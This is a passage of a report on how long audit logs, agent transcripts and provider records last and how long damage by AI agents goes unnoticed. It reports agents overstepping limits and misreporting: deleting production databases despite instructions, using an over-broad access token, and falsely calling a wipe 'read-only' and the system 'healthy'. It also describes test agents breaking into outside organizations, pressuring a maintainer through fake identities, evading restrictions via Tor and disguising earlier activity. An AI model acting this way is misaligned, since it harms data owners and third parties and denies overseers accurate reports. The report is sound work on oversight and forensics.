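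With the default settings, an investigator might see that an agent deleted a database server through MCP, but not what the agent had read beforehand. Log entries for MCP requests have a service name ending in "/mcp", which helps to distinguish them from requests that arrived by another route.

### Transcripts on the user's computer

The agent transcript contains the agent's reasons, and it can also be the only record of what the agent did to individual files. In the case of the 40,000 deletions, it might include the command the agent ran and its output.

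Coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer, typically save their transcripts on the developer's own computer. Transcripts from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, include the contents of files it read and the output of commands it ran, and can include its instructions. As of November 2026, Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. Users can change this period, but the minimum is one day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the deletion a "nasty default behavior" and published a setting that extends the period to 274 years.

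Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also deletes sessions after 30 days by default. According to Google's *Session management*, a saved session includes every tool call with its inputs and outputs, and summaries of the model's reasoning when available. When Gemini CLI deletes a session, it also deletes the associated plans, task lists and activity logs, so an investigator could not use those instead.

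Recent versions of Claude Code, however, have no default age limit for sessions that a user started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves transcripts locally by default, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an optional size limit for the history file but no age limit. If a user sets the size limit, Codex drops the oldest entries first, so heavy use could delete the record of an earlier mistake.

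In the invoice example, the agent set its deletion rule on 1 March. A transcript kept for 30 days would have expired on 31 March, a month before the first invoice disappeared. An accountant who noticed the loss immediately could still have found out which identity set the rule, but not why.

A local transcript can also be deleted along with everything else on the computer that holds it. It may last days instead of a month if a company wipes a departing employee's laptop, or minutes if the company runs its agent on a temporary server and shuts the server down after each task.

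### Copies held by the model provider

Most agents send their instructions and tool results through an API (a software interface) to a model that another company runs, so that company may have a copy. Default retention periods vary even within one provider.

| Record | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, saved responses | At least 30 days |
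| OpenAI API, saved conversations, agents and threads | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic API, inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Chats and coding sessions saved in Anthropic's business products | Until the customer deletes them |
| Codex audit logs, for users signed in through ChatGPT | Up to 30 days |
| Sessions of Google's Deep Research agent on its cloud platform | 7 days |

The OpenAI API periods come from OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026, and the Anthropic periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The seven-day figure comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

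Customers can't necessarily read everything in the table. OpenAI keeps its abuse logs to enforce its own policies, not to help customers investigate accidents. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several companies, can ask it not to store responses. But AWS warns that with some models the data may still be kept for safety review, in which case the customer can't retrieve it.

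Providers may keep some material for much longer when they suspect misuse. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy. This is unlikely to help a company whose agent deleted the wrong files, because the classifiers would not normally flag such a session.

The way an agent signs in also affects what a company can export. OpenAI's *Governance* describes exports of Codex activity that include prompts and responses, but only for use through a ChatGPT login. The exports omit sessions that sign in with an API key, as unattended software commonly does. OpenAI also lists "zero data retention" for Codex's command-line tool and editor extension as a feature of ChatGPT Enterprise. A company that plans to rely on the exports can run a test session and check that it appears in them.

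### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, a model provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Companies ask for this to protect confidential information, but if a company loses its own transcript, the provider will generally have no copy.

Zero retention applies only to the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes it separately from the transcripts that Claude Code saves on the user's computer, which are kept for 30 days by default. For a company with zero retention, those local files may be the only full record of the agent's work.

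OpenAI must approve a customer for zero data retention. It then leaves the customer's content out of its abuse logs and ignores any request to save a response. But several features that developers use to build agents, including saved conversations and threads, may still store data. If the agent sends data to another company's MCP server, that company's retention policy applies.

Anthropic has restricted zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors up to version 5.2, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. As of November 2026, eligible customers could still get zero retention for the Fable models under a temporary arrangement. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026),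 Anthropic described the policy as essential for detecting attacks "that span multiple requests".

OpenAI takes a different approach to the same problem with its Private Safety Processing system, which looks for patterns of misuse across requests and sends OpenAI a limited safety signal without exposing the text. The customer can hold the underlying data on its own infrastructure, and Anthropic is introducing a similar storage option. These systems could leave companies with more records of their agents' work, but both are meant to detect misuse, so a company would need to check whether it can search the stored data before treating it as a transcript archive.

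### Where the reason can outlast the audit entry

Unlike most coding agents, Microsoft 365 Copilot by default keeps the text of an exchange longer than its audit record. The audit record, which Purview stores separately from the text, expires after 180 days by default. Microsoft stores prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where most stay until the user deletes the chat, someone requests deletion of the user's Copilot history, or a retention policy removes them.

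Compliance administrators can search this folder with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tools for legal and internal investigations. In the earlier SharePoint example, an eDiscovery search of the manager's mailbox might still have found the instructions to the agent after Purview's audit record had expired.

GitHub, where developers store and review code, links an agent's action to the reason for it more directly than the cloud providers do. Its audit log covers the last 180 days of agent activity. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields that identify the actor as an AI agent, name the person who started the work, and give the agent session's identifier if there was a session. On AWS, an investigator usually has to match a log entry to a transcript by comparing times and accounts.

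Each commit (a saved set of changes) by GitHub's own coding agent also contains a permanent link to the agent's session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The commit normally remains in the project's history after the audit entry has expired, so an investigator can still follow the link if GitHub still has the session log.

### Closing an account can delete its logs

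A company that closes the AWS account holding its logs can lose them, even if it was paying to keep them for seven years. After a waiting period, typically 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the closed account's storage buckets, including any that contain a trail's log files. It also deletes any event data stores, the containers that CloudTrail Lake uses.

Companies with many AWS accounts usually group them into an organization, which one management account controls. The record of who closed an account is in that management account. In AWS re:Post's *more details needed about terminated AWS account*, a customer asked who had closed an account more than 90 days earlier and was told to look for a CloseAccount event there. But the management account's event history also lasts 90 days, so without a trail, the evidence of who closed an account would expire at around the time AWS deleted the closed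 account's contents.

In Google Cloud, the _Required log bucket is part of the project where the activity took place. A company should therefore assume that deleting a project puts its 400-day log at risk, and copy the log to another project first. Google Cloud does not automatically store copied Admin Activity entries in the destination project's _Required or _Default bucket, so the customer has to create a sink in that project to store them.

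Deleting a departing employee's Microsoft 365 account does not necessarily delete their Copilot exchanges. Microsoft moves messages that are subject to retention to an inactive mailbox, where they can still be found through eDiscovery. This applies when one user leaves, not when a company closes its whole Microsoft 365 tenant (its organization-wide account), so a company planning to close its tenant should export its records first.

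### What is left of one agent run

The table below covers an invented run in which an agent deletes 40,000 files one by one, removes the empty container that held them, overwrites a database table and edits a document in SharePoint. It shows the same work on different services, so no single company would have every row. It assumes that settings are at their defaults, nothing has been exported, and nobody has deleted a transcript or closed an account. "After 30 days" means just after a 30-day window ends.

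| Record | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days | After 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 file deletions, AWS or Google Cloud | Never recorded | Never recorded | Never recorded | Never recorded |
| Deletion of the bucket, AWS | Available | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| Deletion of the bucket, Google Cloud | Available | Available | Available | Expired |
| Deletion of the storage account, Azure | Available | Expired | Expired | Expired |
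| Overwritten table, BigQuery | Expired | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| SharePoint edit, E3 user | Available | Available | Expired | Expired |
| SharePoint edit, E5 user | Available | Available | Available | Expired |
| Audit record of the Copilot exchange | Available | Available | Expired | Expired |
| Text of the Copilot exchange | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Claude Code (command line) or Gemini CLI transcript | Expired | Expired | Expired | Expired |
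| Codex transcript on the user's computer | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Anthropic API inputs and outputs | Expired | Expired | Expired | Expired |

An AWS customer using Claude Code would have one AWS log entry left after 30 days, showing who deleted the bucket but not why or what was in it. After 90 days, a customer using Codex could still have the agent's record of what it did, but no AWS log entry to check it against.

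## How late is damage by agents and other automation noticed?

In most public cases, someone noticed the damage within minutes or hours. Among the cases below, the longest delay was about three months for an AI agent and at least a year for ordinary automation. These cases probably understate the usual delay, because damage that nobody notices never becomes public. Studies of documents and code edited by AI systems suggest that some errors last for weeks or months.

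| Incident | Action | Noticed | Who noticed | What helped explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database | July 2025 | Same session | The user | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI destroys a user's files | Mid-2025 | Same session | The user | Agent transcript |
| Claude Code deletes the DataTalks.Club platform | 26 February 2026, about 11 pm | Within an hour | The owner | AWS's list of database events, AWS support |
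| Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database | April 2026 | Almost at once | The company, when its service failed | The agent's later explanation |
| Claude Code empties Wisp's database | Before 10 July 2026 | Not stated, at least 72 seconds later | A returning user | Database's internal tables, agent transcript |
| Coding agent empties a Supabase database | Late July 2026 | Ten minutes into the session | The developer | Not stated |
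| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 19–20 July (OpenAI) | The victim, then the operator | Hugging Face's analysis of the agents' actions |
| Agents target outsiders during a UK government test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | The institute's security team | Network monitoring, agent transcripts |
| Claude models break into three organizations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Stored agent transcripts |
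| Google Cloud deletes UniSuper's private cloud | Set up in early 2023 | May 2024 | The customer, when its systems failed | Google's internal review |

### Losses noticed within minutes or hours

When an agent deletes something in constant use, the resulting failure alerts people to the damage. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted the production (live) database of a user, Jason Lemkin, after he had told it not to touch anything. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, a blog post about recovering from agents' mistakes, the agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. He tried anyway and got his data back.

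Vanlightly also describes a user who asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one by trying to move them into the missing folder. It then listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete. The user could see that the files were gone.

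The DataTalks.Club case has the most precise timeline. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages, but Grigorev had left that list on his old computer, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev gave it the old list, and its next deletion command removed the real platform instead.

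The deletion happened at about 11 pm on 26 February 2026. Grigorev checked the course website, found it down and opened a support ticket with AWS around midnight. The deletion had also removed the backups he could see, but AWS found one he couldn't see and restored the database from it 24 hours after the loss. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows.

PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, lost its database in April 2026 when an AI coding agent deleted it. The agent was working on a test system in the code editor Cursor when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Techzine reports that it found an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts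 the outage at 30 hours.

PocketOS's customers were missing recent bookings, so the deletion was bound to be noticed soon. It also exposed an older weakness in the company's backups, which were on the same volume that the agent deleted. The most recent other restore point was months old. A badly placed backup does no visible harm until someone needs it, so if an agent set up backups this way, the fault could remain long after the log entry for its work had expired.

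### A wipe that the agent reported as harmless

An agent can destroy data and report that everything is fine. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026 by the blogging-software company Wisp, describes an incident that was discovered when a returning user logged in and got a new account. Apart from that account, the company's production database was empty.

Claude Code had caused the loss by running a command that compares the intended structure of a database with its actual structure. The command, part of a tool called Prisma, needs a "shadow" database that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent gave it the address of the production database both as the database to compare and as the shadow database. Just before running the command, the agent described its work as "Read-only checks only", and just afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy".

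The agent ran the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the damage first had a visible effect 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51, when the first new account appeared. The article does not say when the team noticed, but three users had new accounts by the time the team examined the table. On a service where people log in once a month, the same wipe could have gone unnoticed for weeks, and anyone relying on the agent's report would have had no reason to look.

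Wisp's team checked its cloud provider's audit logs for database operations such as automated restores and found none in the relevant period. An agent that connects directly to a database can bypass the cloud provider's management interface, so its commands may leave no management event. The agent's transcript contained the destructive command.

A developer who was watching noticed the same mistake faster. *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database records the developer's report that a coding agent reset a personal project's live database by using that database's address for the shadow database. Prisma, which makes the database tool involved, describes what appears to be the same case, from late July 2026. In its account, the developer saw ten minutes into the session that every table was empty.

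### Agents that acted for days

Damage to someone else's systems can be harder for an agent's operator to notice, because the operator's own services keep working. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

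Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it the same day, apparently without knowing of its agents' role. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI identified related activity on 19 July. On 20 July, 11 days after the attack began, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

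The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed its own incident sooner. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents altogether took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

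The agents did this between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The activity therefore went unnoticed for three days at most. AISI's follow-up report of 23 October 2026 is about why the model behaved as it did, not when anyone noticed.

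AISI might easily have noticed later. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents' behavior during the exercise. An agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and doing the same over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a person checking only what was still visible on GitHub could have missed part of what had happened.

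### Intrusions found after about three months

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own hacking tests for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. These six runs affected three organizations.

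A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organization's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

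The earliest incidents date to April 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the first suspicious transcripts that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The first incident was therefore discovered 84 to 113 days after it happened, depending on its date in April. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on 27 July, so the delay was four days longer for them. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

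This case is more informative than those of the deleted databases. Nothing had visibly broken, so the victims had no outage to investigate, and Anthropic found the intrusions only because it had kept the transcripts and had a reason to search them. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the tests as they ran or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the delay might have been much longer.

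This case is unusual because the models were trying to break into systems as part of a test, a task few companies give their agents. But an ordinary agent could also change permissions or copy data in another organization's systems without interrupting anything. It is hard to find well-documented public cases in which an ordinary business agent corrupted records, permissions or bills and nobody noticed for weeks.

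### A blank setting that took effect after a year

The UniSuper case shows how long automation can take to turn a small mistake into damage, although no AI agent was involved. UniSuper is an Australian pension fund that ran some of its systems in a private cloud hosted by Google. In early 2023, Google's staff left one setting blank when they used an internal tool to set up one of these private clouds.

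According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the tool filled the gap with a default fixed term of one year, which nobody knew about at the time. When the term ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud. It sent no warning because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested. On 8 May 2024, UniSuper (2024) and Google confirmed in a joint statement that a mistake during setup had led to the deletion.

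UniSuper easily noticed that its systems were down. Almost all of the discovery delay, at least 12 months, passed before any damage occurred, whereas in the invoice example about half of the delay came after the damage had begun. Better monitoring of UniSuper's services would have shortened the delay by minutes at most. Only a check of the setting itself could have revealed the problem before the outage, and UniSuper had not configured that setting.

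After the incident, Google Cloud searched its records and manually reviewed every other private cloud of this type to make sure none was due for deletion in the same way. Backups in Google's separate file storage survived and helped UniSuper recover, though the work took several days around the clock.

### Documents that lose content without anyone noticing

A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a deleted database, because the spreadsheet still opens normally. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of this kind of damage language models cause when they edit the same documents repeatedly.

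The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document and several pairs of tasks. In each pair, the second task reverses the first. For example, a model might have to split a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so any difference from the original counts as damage.

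The researchers put 19 models through ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, per environment. For each field, they wrote a program that compares the meaning of the two documents, not just their wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while reordering the ingredients has no effect.

Across all 19 models, an average of 50% of the documents' content ended up missing or wrong. For the three best models, whose results are in the table, the average was 25%. A severe error here is a drop of at least ten percentage points in one round trip.

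| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a severe error by interaction 2 | By 10 | By 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% |

Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then seriously damaged the document in one, so individual documents did not follow the slow decline seen in the averages. Severe errors accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Someone who finds the first few edits accurate could therefore come to trust an agent shortly before it seriously damages the document.

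For the three best models, between 70% and 81% of the runs with a severe error had their first one by the tenth interaction. If an agent edited a company's accounts once a week and someone checked them after the twentieth edit, the first severe error would usually be at least ten weeks old.

Weaker models mostly delete content, while the best ones mostly keep it but introduce errors. Errors are probably harder to notice than deletions, because a reader may spot a missing section but has to know the right figure to recognize a wrong one. Four of the models did worse, by an average of six percentage points, when given tools to read and write files and run code. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, though, and better agent software might have closed the gap.

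Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it without loss. Broken code often fails when someone runs it, but errors in a set of accounts cause no similar failure. Agents may therefore do the most damage in the kinds of document where errors are hardest to detect.

The experiment measured damage but did not measure how long people take to notice it. It was a simulation in which nobody checked the work between steps, and the models it tested are no longer the newest. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models probably do less damage. As errors become rarer, though, people may check for them less often.

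### How long defects in agent-written code last

Public code projects give a better idea of how long mistakes survive. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran automated checks on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, then checked whether those problems were still in the latest version of the project.

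The researchers found 484,366 problems. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6% could make a program fail or misbehave, and about 5% were security risks. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Problems followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
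| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain is about the same for the oldest problems as for the newest. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the older ones would remain. One explanation is that most problems disappear early, and those that survive the first few months tend to stay. The table can't prove this, because the groups contain different problems from different periods.

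The time before a fix varies widely. In one project, code that concealed errors was fixed within hours. In an Intel project, code that crashed because it used an undefined constant stayed for three weeks. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin added a reference to a variable that did not exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. The program failed only when someone used that function, so the error could go unseen until then. Another of Devin's mistakes, a web request with no time limit, dates from December 2024 and was still there when the researchers checked.

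How long a problem stays in the code is only a rough guide to how long it goes unnoticed. Developers may know about an unused variable and leave it, or they may delete a serious error by chance while rewriting a file. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the problems reported by the automated checks by hand and found that about 14% were not real.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked individual lines of code rather than defects. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in 215 projects. Some of the pull requests came from agents and some from people. By the end of 2025, developers had changed between a quarter and two-fifths of the lines, depending on who or what had written them. Half of those changes came more than 40 days after the code was accepted. Many were improvements rather than repairs. Bug fixes made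 up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's code.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and found a larger difference. Developers changed agents' code about as often as people's overall, but corrected it at a 46% higher rate. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that accepted more changes without review. This fits the idea that review catches mistakes early, though projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

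The disagreement may come from how researchers decide which changes count as corrections. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reran five published study designs on one dataset. Xia and Miller's finding about corrections depended on how each change's purpose was classified, so it is unclear whether agents' code needs more repair than people's. For log retention, this comparison matters less than how long mistakes last, which can be months for agents and people alike.

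Defects in code are also unusually easy to trace. Git, the system that stores these projects' histories, normally keeps every commit with its author and date, so researchers could trace a defect back to an AI assistant more than nine months later. Researchers studying permission changes in AWS the same way would find only the last 90 days of entries in the default record.

### Why public cases lean towards fast discovery

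Sudden, dramatic losses are newsworthy. The owner knows what happened, often has the agent's admission on the screen, and can publish an account within days. The case may then be added to incident collections. The OECD's monitor links its entries to press articles, so damage that no journalist has covered is unlikely to appear there.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose agents cause 100 losses that people notice within a day and 100 that they notice only after more than three months. If 20 of the fast cases become public but only one of the slow ones does, readers might conclude that people notice about 95% of agents' damage within a day, when the true figure is half.

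Damage that is noticed late is also harder to trace to an agent. By the time someone finds a wrong permission or a missing file, the agent transcript and the audit entry may both have expired, and the company may record the problem as a technical fault or an employee's mistake. Even in code, where the history survives, Liu and colleagues could identify AI-written commits only when the tool had left a recognizable mark, and tools often don't leave one.

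People can also disagree about an agent's role when the facts are recent. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. A company that can't settle whether AI contributed to a major outage within weeks is unlikely to settle it for a small error from the previous year.

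Some slow cases have not had time to appear. As of 5 December 2026, damage that takes 400 days to notice could be known only if the agent acted on or before 31 October 2025. Companies have given agents much more work since then, and any mistakes in that work that take at least 400 days to notice have not yet been found.

None of this proves that damage is often noticed late. Many agents work in short sessions with a person watching, on things that people use every day, and most of their mistakes may be noticed quickly. The better test is to search agents' past work without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic did this and found three incidents in 141,006 runs, and neither of the two victims it reached had detected the activity. AISI is now auditing its past tests for behavior that it may have missed.

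## How often does the record expire before anyone looks?

No published study appears to measure how often an audit log expires before anyone investigates damage by an AI agent. Such a study would need the dates when each agent made its mistake, someone noticed the damage and someone searched the log, and companies rarely publish all three. The closest figures are for security breaches, where investigators measure how long intruders go unnoticed. If agents' mistakes took as long to find as breaches do overall, about one in five would be found only after the relevant entries in a 90-day log had expired. Among the kinds of intruder that stay hidden longest, more than half go unnoticed for over 90 days.

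### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for its customers, has published the most detailed figures in *M-Trends 2026*. The report covers its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. It measures dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a system before someone detects them. The equivalent for an agent's mistake is the discovery delay.

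The median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days, well within a 90-day window. But the median doesn't show how often dwell time exceeds the window and logs expire too soon, so the full distribution is more useful.

| Time before detection | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| 8–30 days | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| 31 days–6 months | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| 6 months–1 year | 5.9% | 5.6% |
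| 1–5 years | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 0.5% | 0.2% |

In 2025, 38% of intrusions went undetected for more than 30 days, which is how long Google Cloud keeps Data Access entries by default and how long Claude Code usually keeps its transcripts. About 12% went undetected for more than six months, roughly the standard retention period in Microsoft 365, and 6% for more than a year.

Mandiant doesn't report the share of all intrusions that lasted more than 90 days, the retention window in AWS and Azure, but it must be between 12% and 38%. If the intrusions that lasted between 31 days and six months were spread evenly over that range, the share would be 28%. The true figure is probably lower, because shorter intrusions tend to be more common than longer ones.

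The median length of an intrusion can also move in the opposite direction from the share that last more than six months. From 2024 to 2025, the median rose from 11 days to 14, while that share fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. Both used to be much higher. The median was 416 days in 2011, and as recently as 2018 about a third of intrusions lasted more than six months.

Spies and North Korean IT workers stay hidden for much longer than other intruders. The IT workers use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and earn money for their government. The median dwell time for each group was 122 days, so at least half of these cases outlasted a 90-day window by a month or more. Several of the IT workers went undetected for over a year.

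### Why IBM's figure is so much higher

In IBM's annual study of data breaches, the delay is much longer. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). They took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's article on the study, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

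Most of the difference could arise because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. A few intrusions that last for years raise the mean a lot but barely affect the median. Even if every case in Mandiant's table had taken the shortest time its row allows, the mean would be 45 days, more than three times the median. The two studies also cover different organizations and may date the start of a breach differently.

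If IBM's cases are spread out in the same way as Mandiant's, IBM's mean of 183 days implies a median of only about 20 days, and around 15% of breaches would outlast a 180-day window. The mean therefore doesn't show that half of all breaches outlast the window.

A company that discovers a breach and does not save a copy of its log could lose another two months of entries during the 64 days of containment. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the US law firm Baker Donelson, adds that breaches of data stored in several places took longest to identify and contain, at 256 days compared with 247 for all breaches. Damage by agents that work across several services may also take longer to identify and contain.

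### An estimate for each window

A simple formula can fill in the missing figure for 90 days and give estimates for other windows. Delays can't be negative, and most are short while a few are very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows the familiar bell curve, often describes data like this reasonably well. Under that assumption,

share of cases that outlast the window = 1 − Φ((ln R − ln m) / σ).

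Here R is the retention window in days, m is the median delay, and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The spread, σ, measures how much the delays vary. When σ is 1, about two-thirds of delays fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and when σ is 2.1, within a factor of about 8.

For all of Mandiant's cases, m is 14 days, and a σ of 2.1 fits the longer delays well. These values give 36% of cases above 30 days, 11% above six months and 6% above a year, compared with actual figures of 38%, 12% and 6%. The fit is worse for delays under a month, but that doesn't affect the results for a 90-day window.

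For a 90-day window, (ln 90 − ln 14) / 2.1 = (4.50 − 2.64) / 2.1 = 0.89. About 81% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, so about 19% of cases outlast the window.

The table shows the same calculation for other windows and other delays.

| Window | All Mandiant cases (median 14, σ = 2.1) | IBM (mean 183, σ = 2.1 assumed) | Spies or IT workers (median 122, σ = 1 assumed) | Spies or IT workers (median 122, σ = 2 assumed) |
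|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 36% | 43% | 92% | 76% |
| 90 days | 19% | 24% | 62% | 56% |
| 180 days | 11% | 15% | 35% | 42% |
| 365 days | 6% | 8% | 14% | 29% |
| 400 days | 6% | 8% | 12% | 28% |

Mandiant does not publish the distribution for these groups, so the last two columns show how much the results depend on σ. The result for 90 days is fairly secure because the median is above 90 days, which means more than half of the cases last longer than that whatever σ is. The result for a year is much less certain, since doubling σ doubles the share of cases that last longer than a year.

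These estimates assume that someone searches the log on the day they discover the problem. Any delay before the search effectively shortens the retention window, R, by the same amount. A one-month delay reduces a 90-day window to 60 days and raises the share in the first column from 19% to 24%. With a 400-day window, the same delay adds only about half a percentage point.

### Storm-0558: a stolen key and no log of the theft

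In May and June 2023, hackers broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators have linked it to China. The hackers forged login tokens, which prove a user's identity, with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

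Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) gives the explanation the company then considered most probable for how the hackers got the key. It says that a Microsoft system crashed in April 2021, that a copy of the system's memory, including the key, ended up on a less protected network, and that the hackers later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to that copy. Microsoft said it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, "due to log retention policies".

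In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found any such copy containing the key. In November 2023, it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it realized soon after publication that its account was inaccurate. Microsoft also investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption.

Older logs might not have shown how the hackers stole the key, because the theft might have happened in some way that the logs did not cover. But they could have helped Microsoft confirm its theory or drop it. The hackers were in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and the State Department noticed the email intrusion on 15 June 2023. If the hackers stole the key during the earlier break-in, about 22 to 26 months passed before anyone had a reason to look. A 400-day record of the theft would have expired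 at least eight months before then.

Short log retention also left some doubt about when the email intrusion began. Microsoft gave the date as 15 May 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have started earlier, because the logs were kept for a standard 30 days. Microsoft's date is 31 days before the State Department noticed the intrusion, which is about as far back as the logs would go, so they can't rule out earlier activity. The hackers set up the first known server for the attack in mid-May, which gives some independent support for a start around then.

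The State Department detected the intrusion because it had paid for a more expensive Microsoft license that included a log of access to individual mailboxes. The department had written its own alert for unusual activity in that log. Without the log, it would have had neither the alert nor the evidence to investigate, and the hackers might have gone unnoticed for longer. Better logging can therefore shorten the discovery delay as well as help explain what happened.

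### BRICKSTORM: 393 days on average

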